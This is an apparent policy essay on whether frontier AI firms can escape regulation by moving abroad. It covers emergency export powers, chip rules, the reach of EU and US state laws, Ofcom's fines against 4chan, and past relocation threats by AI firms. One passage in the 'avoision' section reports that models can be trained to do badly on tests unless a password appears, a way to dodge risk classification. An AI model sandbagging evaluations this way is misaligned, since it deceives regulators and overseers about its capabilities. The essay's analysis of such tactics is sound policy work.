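The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling is consistent with Redwood Research's view. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the nine justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't let a president impose tariffs. President Trump had relied on the act's power to "regulate" imports, but the Court held that regulating doesn't include taxing, and that a tariff differs in kind from the things the act does authorise, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. Stopping a firm's money at the border is a prohibition. The Court also described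 the act's powers as covering domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce.

A firm could use one part of the ruling to argue that Congress never clearly allowed a president to stop an American company from moving abroad. In that part, Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices wrote that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress before claiming a power of great economic importance, even under emergency laws. But the other six justices did not join that part, and "prevent or prohibit" supports a freeze much more clearly than "regulate" supported a tariff.

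The firm's better argument is probably that the threat isn't foreign. The act requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a firm that leaves because Congress has taxed it is an American company reacting to an American law. Redwood Research thinks that frontier AI falling outside American control would count as a foreign threat, and presidents have read the act broadly, with dozens of emergencies still in force. Still, a judge could reasonably doubt that a country becomes a threat merely because an American company wants to move there.

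A firm with the law on its side could still lose because a court ruling might come too late. The tariffs had been in force for about a year before the Supreme Court struck them down. If the government froze a frontier firm's accounts in the middle of a move, the firm couldn't pay its staff for a year while it waited for a judgment. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, although the order's legal basis was open to serious challenge.

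### Moving the head office and renting American computers

The most practical objection to Redwood Research's argument is that a firm could move abroad without taking any chips with it. It could make a Canadian company its legal parent, move its executives to Toronto and keep renting data centres in Texas.

The government could still order the American cloud companies to cut such a firm off, so Redwood Research doesn't count this as independence. But a firm might settle for less than independence. The move might free it from a tax based on where its head office was, but not from a safety rule on training large models, because the training would still happen in Texas.

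Moving could also leave the firm worse off. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the definition of a foreign national behind the June letter included organisations that aren't incorporated in the United States. That would cover the new Canadian parent. If Commerce repeated the June order, the parent would need a licence for the firm's models.

A president could try to stop even this kind of move by blocking the exchange of shares that creates the foreign parent. The act's coverage of securities exports gives some basis for this. It is less certain that a president would try, because the laboratories, chips and taxable payrolls would all remain in the country.

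### Staff who leave one at a time

Redwood Research's argument does not rule out researchers emigrating. The emergency act exempts ordinary travel costs, including living expenses abroad, and Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money. Mistral, the leading French AI company, began this way in 2023, when former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris.

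Redwood Research thinks that people who leave a firm probably could not compete with it using only what they remember. It offers no evidence for this, and the claim is doubtful over several years, because researchers who know which methods worked can avoid repeating expensive failures. They would mainly struggle to get enough computing power and money, and the American government could make that harder by refusing chip licences. If it did not, well-known researchers with a wealthy foreign backer could probably build a serious competitor. This would be the kind of leakage David Sacks warns about, although the original firm would remain in the United States and subject to its rules.

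### Whether a president would act

The Trump administration has allowed American companies to sell advanced chips to China, the main rival. A government that permits those sales might not try very hard to keep an AI laboratory from moving to Canada. Redwood Research answers that chip sales leave profits, jobs and tax revenue with American chip companies, whereas a departing laboratory takes them away. Officials can also justify the sales as making other countries rely on American technology, and can stop them later, but they can't easily bring back a laboratory that has left.

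Those are good reasons to expect a president to treat the cases differently, but they show only that blocking a departure would make sense, not that a president would do it. Chip policy has often not followed the most sensible reading of American interests, and the agencies disagree about it.

The chip rule of November 2026 is an example. The United States already barred companies based in China from buying the most advanced chips, but those companies rented them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the practice to the early 2020s and notes that an October 2023 rule against exporting chips to third countries "for" a Chinese company left unclear whether renting counted. Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, renting counts. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data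 centre that will give companies from China, Macau or some 20 other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small by frontier standards, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The government took about three years to close a gap that many people in the industry knew about, but only a few hours to shut down Anthropic's models. A sudden, public departure by one firm would be more like the Anthropic case, and a president could stop it with a few letters. If several firms moved their growth overseas over five years, officials might respond as slowly as they did to Chinese companies renting chips.

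The rule may not survive in its present form. The Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power as a service wasn't an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also backed a bill in Congress to give it the authority for such a rule, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government, since the department said the rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

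The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. A frontier firm that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose that exemption for its own data centres there. The government can add countries to the list, so it could impose the same licence requirement on a firm that moved elsewhere.

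### Building abroad without leaving

American firms are building more in other countries, and President Trump has begun to treat this as a kind of departure. In September 2026 Google announced that it would invest $15 billion in AI and energy infrastructure for three data centres in Finland. According to Information Age, Trump singled out that project on 20 November when he threatened his "tremendous tax", and said that his administration was not allowing it to happen. The Straits Times reported that he had not yet told his officials about the tax.

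The tariff ruling makes the threat hard to carry out. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the Court held that the emergency act doesn't pass any of that power to the president. Trump would therefore need a law, and his party lost control of Congress in that month's elections. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so even Congress couldn't tax the chips on their way to Finland, though it could probably tax an American company's profits from a data centre there. Trump could more quickly require licences for the chips and then refuse to grant them, which is the power that Redwood Research describes.

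A tax like this could also backfire, because if it applied only to American companies, it would make a foreign headquarters more attractive, at least to a firm that planned to build mostly abroad. It might also be easy to avoid, because Trump didn't say whether it would apply to data centres that American companies only lease. In Australia, specialist operators that rent space to many customers own 87% of data-centre capacity, according to the industry body Data Centres Australia. OpenAI has agreed to be the first major customer of a A$7 billion site that the Australian company NextDC plans in Western Sydney, and Anthropic would also be a tenant in Queensland. A tax that applied only to building data centres would not cover either arrangement.

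Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, defended the projects by arguing that keeping all the infrastructure in one country is a vulnerability for the Americans too. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, worried instead about Australia's dependence on the United States, saying that if one press conference in Washington can cast doubt on Australia's plans, "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." Both assume that an American company in Australia remains American.

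The Gulf states have also attracted American firms. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a large computing site in Abu Dhabi, with support from both governments. The project needed American support because US rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to most of the Middle East. A firm that moved to Abu Dhabi to escape US regulation would still need the US government's permission to get those chips.

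A firm that keeps expanding abroad can eventually have most of its computing there without moving any installed chips. Suppose a firm has 100 units of computing, 90 of them in the United States, and each year it doubles its total and puts three-quarters of the new capacity abroad. After one year 115 of its 200 units are in the United States, and after two years 165 of 400, or about 41%. Redwood Research expects the government to resist a gradual move like this as well. It cites the Biden administration's requirement that companies keep at least half of their computing in the United States, but that requirement was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule repealed. No equivalent limit has replaced it.

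### Foreign offers

Foreign governments have noticed that American firms now have reasons to be unhappy at home. After the June order cut off European businesses and governments from Fable 5, Austria reportedly urged the EU to consider encouraging Anthropic to expand its presence in Europe, arguing that European law is predictable. That could appeal to a firm despite claims that the AI Act would keep such firms out, because a firm may prefer strict rules it can plan for to a lenient government that can abruptly shut off its main product.

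Toma, who describes the Austrian proposal, doubts that it would protect Anthropic much. American companies have about 70% of Europe's cloud market, and the chips depend on American suppliers. A government that controls even one essential input has leverage over the firm, so Anthropic could still be exposed to an order from Washington after moving its staff and legal seat to Vienna. Moving might give it more stable rules for its European business, but it could also get those by opening a larger office in Europe and keeping its headquarters in San Francisco.

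## Rules that still apply after a firm moves, and activity they do not reach

A frontier AI firm that left the United States would still have to follow the rules of every country where it sold its products. Governments have long applied their laws to foreign companies that deal with people in their territory. For example, they forbid overseas manufacturers to sell unsafe toys in local shops. Whether a law reaches foreign companies depends on its scope clause, which defines whom it covers. Enforcing the law against a company abroad is a separate and often harder problem.

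### What four laws cover

The EU's AI Act is mostly market-based. Article 2 covers providers, the companies that develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name, if they place it on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A San Francisco firm that sells a chatbot to Germans has to comply, and would still have to if it moved to Toronto. The article also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, if they are in the EU. It covers providers and deployers based elsewhere "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If a Canadian recruiter used a system in Toronto to rank job applicants for a client in Paris, the act would probably apply to the recruiter.

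This leaves a gap that matters for the most capable models. A firm could train a model in California and use it only for its own research there, without selling it in Europe. The act probably wouldn't apply, even if thieves later copied the model and used it against European targets.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to any company that handles personal data through an establishment in the EU. Under Article 3, this holds "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not", so a company can't escape the law by moving only its servers. The law also applies to companies with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. If a French AI firm with customers in France and Brazil moved everything to New York, it would no longer owe GDPR duties to its customers in Brazil, but it would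 still owe them to its customers in France.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main definition does not mention location. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere, so courts would probably require some link to California, most obviously sales to Californians. A firm that moved to Texas and kept its Californian customers would probably still have to publish its framework, although the law's whistleblower protections might no longer apply once its staff stopped working in California.

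The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". If a firm closed its New York laboratory but kept selling to New Yorkers, it would still be deploying models in the state, so the bill would still have applied to them. This undercuts the AI Alliance's warning that laboratories might have to move research out of the state.

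The table shows what a firm would gain by relocating while keeping all its customers.

| Law | What brings a firm under it | What relocation escapes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Selling in the EU, using AI while based there, or producing output that people use there | Duties as a deployer, if nobody uses the output in the EU |
| GDPR | An establishment in the EU, or serving or monitoring people there | Duties to people outside the EU |
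| SB 53 | Training a model above the threshold, probably with some link to California | Perhaps the protections for staff |
| RAISE Act (2025 text) | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Nothing |

### When firms apply one market's rules everywhere

A market-based rule can also change what a firm does in other countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. Firms sometimes follow EU rules worldwide, without any other government asking them to, because one standard is cheaper than several.

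Bradford sets five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the political will to make strict rules and the capacity to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, rather than something mobile, such as capital. The firm must also find it impractical to separate what it does for that market from what it does for others.

The EU meets the first four conditions reasonably well for AI. It is one of the world's largest markets, it has an AI Office to oversee general-purpose models, and its AI Act is stricter than American federal law. European customers stay in Europe even if the seller moves. A rule that applied only to models trained in the EU would fail the fourth condition, because firms can train elsewhere.

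Whether the fifth condition holds depends on the rule. A firm trains a large model once, at great expense, and can then cheaply add different filters, features and terms for each country. Suppose a European rule requires a $20 million test before release. The firm pays for the test once and releases the tested model everywhere, since doing so costs nothing extra. Suppose another rule requires a filter that would lose the firm $50 million a year in sales if used outside Europe. If a separate European version costs $5 million a year to run, the firm will use the filter only in Europe.

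Rules on training and testing are more likely to spread beyond the place that sets them than rules on what a product may do. Published documents also reach people elsewhere, so anyone in Berlin can read a safety framework that a firm published to satisfy California, whereas a confidential report to the EU's AI Office does nothing for people outside the EU. Firms can also release a model in the United States first and finish the European paperwork later, in which case testing for EU rules might come too late to protect American users.

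Separating users by country is easier than separating them by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do reliably when the Commerce Department ordered it in June 2026 to cut off foreigners. A website can estimate a visitor's country from their internet address, though visitors can disguise it. Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict by country, because a developer's licence can forbid use in the EU but the developer can't stop someone there from downloading a copy that someone else has posted.

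### Enforcing rules against a firm with no local assets

Britain's dispute with 4chan, an American message board that hosts pornography and conspiracy theories, shows that a fine can do little against a company with no presence in the country. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It regulates more than 100,000 companies, many of them entirely outside the UK.

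Ofcom can ask a court to confirm the debt and then send bailiffs to seize and sell a company's British assets, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026). If the company has none, Ofcom has to find people and property abroad, and a foreign court has to recognise the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately made this harder by incorporating in places that require companies to disclose little information.

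Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, the first fine under the act, after accusing it of failing to answer requests for information. In March 2026 it added three fines totalling £520,000. The largest, £450,000, was for letting people see pornography without age checks, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026). The company also faced daily penalties of up to £800 if it did not comply by 2 April.

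4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that its demands interfered with their constitutional rights. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*. He said the forums could defend themselves in British courts. He added that, since they had no presence abroad, Ofcom would most likely have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where the forums could ask the courts to protect them. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines, so the dismissal did little to help Ofcom collect its fines.

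Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it couldn't recover the fines. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treated this as an admission that the act is unenforceable in America. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, but Dawes's statement does support him on the fines.

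It supports him less on the act as a whole. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account by the political website Guido Fawkes that companies had paid only two of eleven fines. Of the sites that hadn't paid, four had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing, according to the same account. Ofcom's own figure was 16 fines by March, so the two probably count differently. The four sites that blocked British visitors are a partial success. Ofcom accepts blocking as a way to protect British users, and seven more sites chose it after discussions with the regulator, according to Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites*. These sites left the British market and the harm in Britain mostly ended, except for users who disguise their location.

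When a company won't pay or comply, a regulator can act through other businesses the company depends on. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to drop a site, or internet providers to block it. The act also allows orders against app stores, and the law firm Burges Salmon says a site can be removed from search results too. Ofcom can seek these orders only while a site is breaking its safety duties, and an unpaid fine alone isn't enough. A site can therefore ignore a fine, block British visitors and face no further effective sanction.

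Ofcom wants to close this gap. In *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, its online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, suggested letting courts order blocks over unpaid fines and against sites that have blocked British users but could easily let them back in. He also suggested that orders cover copies of a blocked site without another hearing. He acknowledged that the process would still be slow because it would go through the courts.

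The EU tries to avoid the problem by requiring many foreign companies to appoint an EU representative under the AI Act and the GDPR. This gives regulators someone to contact, but the representative may hold none of the company's money, and a company that ignores the rest of the law can ignore this duty too. In January 2025 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

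Most frontier AI firms are much easier for regulators to reach than 4chan. They have foreign offices, sell subscriptions by card and sell to many business customers through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which have large businesses in Britain. Meta, TikTok and X, which are in a similar position, challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content in the High Court in London. They lost on 30 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*. A developer that publishes free models from abroad and earns nothing in Britain is closer to 4chan's position. A market-based rule may therefore bind OpenAI but miss a smaller rival whose models anyone can download.

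### Restructuring to escape a definition

A firm can also stay in a market and arrange its business so that a rule no longer covers it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", which falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. To qualify, a tactic must follow the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and save the firm money. They sort the tactics firms might use against the AI Act by how much of the act a firm would escape.

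A company might try to avoid the act entirely by running its AI system outside the EU, having an employee there read the output and make a decision, and sending only the decision to Europe. It could then argue that nobody had used the AI's output in the EU. Recital 22, an explanatory passage in the act, aims to prevent circumvention by covering output intended for use in the EU. The company could reply that the only output it intended for the EU was the employee's judgment. Courts have yet to rule on the point, and the reply would look weak if the employee approved everything the system suggested.

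When Google was sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, it argued that its conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois internet addresses.

Moving training outside the EU could work better against copyright rules. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. According to a recital in the Act, the duty applies wherever the training happened. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but don't create duties themselves, so a firm that trained in Texas could argue that the duty doesn't cover that training.

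Other tactics use the act's exemptions. The exemption for scientific research doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm could label a project as research and later use its data or methods in products. There is a precedent in whaling, where Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. Open-source models also have lighter duties, which gives firms a reason to call a model open while restricting its licence or holding back documentation. Calling a model open would help a frontier firm less, because the open-source exemption for general-purpose models excludes those the act classes as posing systemic risk.

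A firm could try to keep its model out of that class. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer could train a large model and use its outputs to teach a smaller one that stays below that threshold and performs nearly as well. It could also pick easy benchmarks, or train a model to do badly on tests unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers have shown that the password method is possible with GPT-4 and Claude. It seems closer to evasion than to avoision, since it resembles Volkswagen's fraudulent use of software that lowered its cars' emissions during tests.

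Yew and colleagues acknowledge that most of these tactics are hypotheses, since firms are still working out how to respond to the act. They cite estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 per system, or up to 17% of development costs. A frontier firm with billions in revenue might restructure to avoid a long delay or to keep its training methods secret, but not to save €400,000. Smaller developers have more reason to care about the cost.

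### Token sales after the 2017 American crackdown

Even if every regulated firm stays and complies, business can shift to other firms. Evidence of this leakage comes from cryptocurrency. In an initial coin offering, or token sale, a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens online. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reported that tokens sold by an investment scheme called the DAO were securities. The same reasoning applied to many other token sales, and the agency soon began to take action against unregistered ones. Europe had no comparable crackdown at the time, and some countries, such as Switzerland and Malta, offered clear or welcoming rules.

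Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted monthly token sales in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. Europe averaged 2.6 sales a month before the July 2017 report and 18.7 afterwards, while the combined average for the other seven regions rose from 3.5 to 18.8. Europe's increase was 13.88 sales a month larger than the average increase per region elsewhere. Before the report, Europe's sales had not been rising faster than those in the other regions.

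That figure makes the shift look larger than it was. Token sales boomed everywhere, and Europe started with about five times as many as the average for the other regions, so it would have gained more sales than they did even if nobody had moved. If Europe had kept its earlier share, the same calculation would still have given about 11. Its share of all sales rose from 43% to 50%, a gain of about 140 of the 2,022 sales after the report. Other versions of the study's analysis, including ones better suited to proportional growth, also found an increase for Europe.

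The extra sales also may not have come from the United States. When Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis for North America instead of Europe, the estimate was slightly positive, at about 1.3 sales a month, whereas an exodus should have made it negative. China banned token sales in September 2017, which could have sent Asian issuers to Europe. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the American report caused the shift, and they note that their data may record where a company registered rather than where its staff worked. Some displacement is plausible, because an earlier study they cite, by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker (2022), found that token sales rose in the short term elsewhere after one country imposed restrictions.

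Token sales were about as mobile as a business can be. A start-up needed only a website, some software and a legal entity, and could sell to buyers around the world with little help from banks at home. Most issuers were new, so they could register somewhere else without moving anything. A frontier AI firm, by contrast, needs data centres, power and hundreds of specialists. The closest parallels in AI are start-ups that haven't yet chosen where to base themselves and small groups that release open models. If the American crackdown moved only a modest share of token sales, it would be surprising if a comparable AI rule moved a larger share of frontier development.

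### Whether rules at home hand the lead to China

The most common leakage argument in AI policy is about China. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that year that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The argument is that safety tests and paperwork slow American developers but not Chinese ones, and that a few months can decide a close race. Customers would then adopt Chinese models, and the United States would lose both the business and any influence over how developers build AI.

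The argument applies to some rules more than others. If an American law covered every model sold in the United States, Chinese firms selling there would face it too, so American firms would be at a disadvantage only in other countries. A law on training or testing in the United States would burden only American developers. Enforcement also matters, because a Chinese developer with no American assets could ignore a fine, as 4chan has done in Britain.

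China also regulates its AI developers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments, algorithm filings and respect for "core socialist values". But officials dropped a proposed licensing requirement for all such services before the rules took effect. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones, which supports Cruz's side.

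Abiri replies that the argument depends on three premises: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow firms enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer despite the added risks. He disputes the first by citing how quickly the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. On a public site where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. He attributes this to falling training costs, openly published models and researchers who change employers. DeepSeek, for example, reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to one that cost American competitors about $100 million, though its total development costs were probably much higher. He concludes that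 countries would accept permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects deregulation to secure a lead for decades, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the next two years will be decisive. If the United States is only a few months ahead, a three-month delay could cost it the lead, so the same narrow gap can support either side. The dispute then depends on the third premise. Abiri argues that racing without safeguards makes countries less safe, because it leaves cyberattacks and misinformation unchecked, spreads the ability to make biological weapons and eventually makes advanced AI harder to control. Whether those dangers outweigh a lead of a few months depends partly on what the most advanced models could do for a military or an intelligence agency in that time.

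His figures also end in February 2025. Developers in both countries have since replaced their best models several times, so the figures don't show how large the gap was in late 2026. They may have understated the gap even for the period they cover, because scores bunch together when the best models approach the top of a test. More recent events, such as the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026, have encouraged the other side.

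The supply of chips probably affects the race more than the cost of complying with safety rules. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. If rules added 17% to American development costs, the highest estimate for the AI Act, and developers paid for this by buying less computing power, the ratio would fall to about eight and a half to one. Washington can change the ratio by much more through export policy. The Trump administration has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent others in South-East Asia.

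Abiri doubts that chip controls protect a lead either. He points out that DeepSeek trained its model on chips that American controls restrict, and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation among those the controls affected. The study covered chipmakers, so it offers little evidence about Chinese laboratories that want to buy chips. If he is right that a tenfold advantage in computing hasn't produced a lasting lead, the cost of compliance is unlikely to determine who leads.

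Delay is a more serious concern than cost. A rule like SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, need not delay a release much. A law that made firms wait six months for government approval before releasing each model could erase a lead of a few months, and its supporters would have to argue that the protection was worth losing that lead.

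## What happened when AI firms spoke of leaving

Between 2023 and 2026, four disputes over rules included public talk of AI firms leaving: one in the EU, two in California and one in Colorado. No frontier AI firm left in any of them. Governments made concessions in most of them, but it is hard to tell whether the talk of leaving was the reason.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act, 2023

The dispute was over which AI systems the EU would treat as "high risk". The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and placed the strictest requirements on systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring. Legislators later considered putting general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, in the same category. OpenAI would then have had to meet those requirements for its GPT models, however its customers used them.

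On 24 May 2023, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI rules, but that "if we can't, we'll cease operating" in Europe, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023). The same day he told Reuters that the draft would be overregulating but that he had heard it would be "pulled back". Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Two days after his London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

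This was a mild threat, since Altman predicted a withdrawal only if compliance proved impossible. It also wasn't very credible, because by leaving, OpenAI would have lost its European customers to Google just as the chatbot market was starting to grow quickly. Four months later the company announced an office in Dublin.

OpenAI's main effort was lobbying, which had started long before. Perrigo (2023) later obtained Commission documents for TIME magazine showing that three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022. That September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI asked them to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass as human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

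The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for. It dropped the amendment and did not automatically classify general-purpose models as high risk. Instead, it created a separate category for "foundation models", with a shorter list of duties such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that an exemption added after OpenAI sent its paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

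Altman's remark can't explain the main change, because two parliamentary committees had approved the separate category on 11 May, 13 days before he spoke. Lobbying is a likelier cause, but Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on large AI providers, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI achieved by itself.

The law that the EU adopted in 2024 also kept general-purpose models out of the automatic high-risk category. During the last negotiations, France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on such models, partly to protect European developers like Mistral. The law was better for OpenAI than the one it had feared in 2022, but it was not especially lenient. It requires developers of the most powerful models, mostly firms like OpenAI, to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

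### California's SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024–2025

SB 1047 would have covered developers that spent more than $100 million training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors from 2026 and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued them.

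The Y Combinator letter against the bill predicted that developers might move out. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but he did not say that OpenAI would leave. Bloomberg reported at the time, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about the state's rules. Pausing an expansion is slightly stronger evidence that a firm might leave than writing a letter, but it is very easy to reverse.

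Wiener replied that the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based. He added that the industry had also predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law, and that it never came. This is a good answer to the threat of relocation. A firm could still withhold a model from Californians, but few would give up customers in the largest state economy to avoid writing a safety plan.

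OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after the legislature made many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. None of the firms relocated.

California gave way in two stages. In August 2024 the legislature amended the bill to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred and to drop a planned state agency for frontier models. Anthropic had sought changes of this kind without threatening to leave. On 29 September Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued in his veto message that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

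In the message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he didn't predict that firms would leave. Earlier that month, he had publicly expressed concern about a chilling effect on developers, especially those building open models. Fear of losing the industry may well have influenced him, but nothing he published shows that it was the deciding factor.

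SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, casts some doubt on his stated reasons for the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it also singles out the largest models. SB 53 kept the requirement for a written safety plan but dropped the requirements for auditors and the ability to shut a model down, along with liability for failing to take reasonable care. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended focusing on transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

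The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The companies that opposed SB 1047 therefore gained more than a year without a state law on frontier models, and then got one much lighter than SB 1047. Days after the law took effect, Bloomberg Law's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026) reported that state legislators were determined to add more AI rules and that companies were lobbying hard against them.

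### OpenAI's restructuring, 2025

OpenAI's other dispute with California was about charity law. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit arm to raise money. By 2025 it wanted to turn that arm into a more conventional company with shareholders, and $19 billion of funding depended on the change. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have sued or set conditions. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, was also reviewing the plan.

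In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California as a last resort if the state obstructed the company's restructuring. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The company never made the threat publicly, but a discussion leaked to the press can worry officials as much as a formal warning, and the firm can still deny it.

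Moving would probably not have solved OpenAI's problem. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), California's charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit was already a Delaware corporation, so a new headquarters in Texas wouldn't have freed it from Attorney General Bonta's oversight while its assets and much of its business remained in California. Bonta could also have asked a court to stop the nonprofit from moving those assets, and Delaware's review would have continued wherever OpenAI moved. A long fight over a move would have been one of the worst outcomes for OpenAI, because investors could have withdrawn their money if the restructuring failed.

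OpenAI kept negotiating. It gave the state formal notice of the restructuring on 10 and 13 October and signed the memorandum on 27 October. Altman then wrote on X that he had told Bonta about two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued, as he said other companies do. This is only Altman's account, and he published it after OpenAI had reached its agreement.

Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and complete. In return, OpenAI promised to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California. The promise is subject to the directors' legal duties and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission, so a board that decided the mission required a move to Texas could argue that the promise allowed it.

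The memorandum also requires the nonprofit to give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The same notice applies to a change of control or of the company's mission. The 21 days start only when OpenAI has supplied all the relevant facts, and it must pay the reasonable cost of any experts the office hires to review the plan. The clause doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so the office would still need grounds to go to court to stop a move.

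OpenAI probably gained more from the deal, since it got the restructuring its investors had demanded. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions tried and failed to block it. The state gained regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and several commitments on safety. For example, a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety questions.

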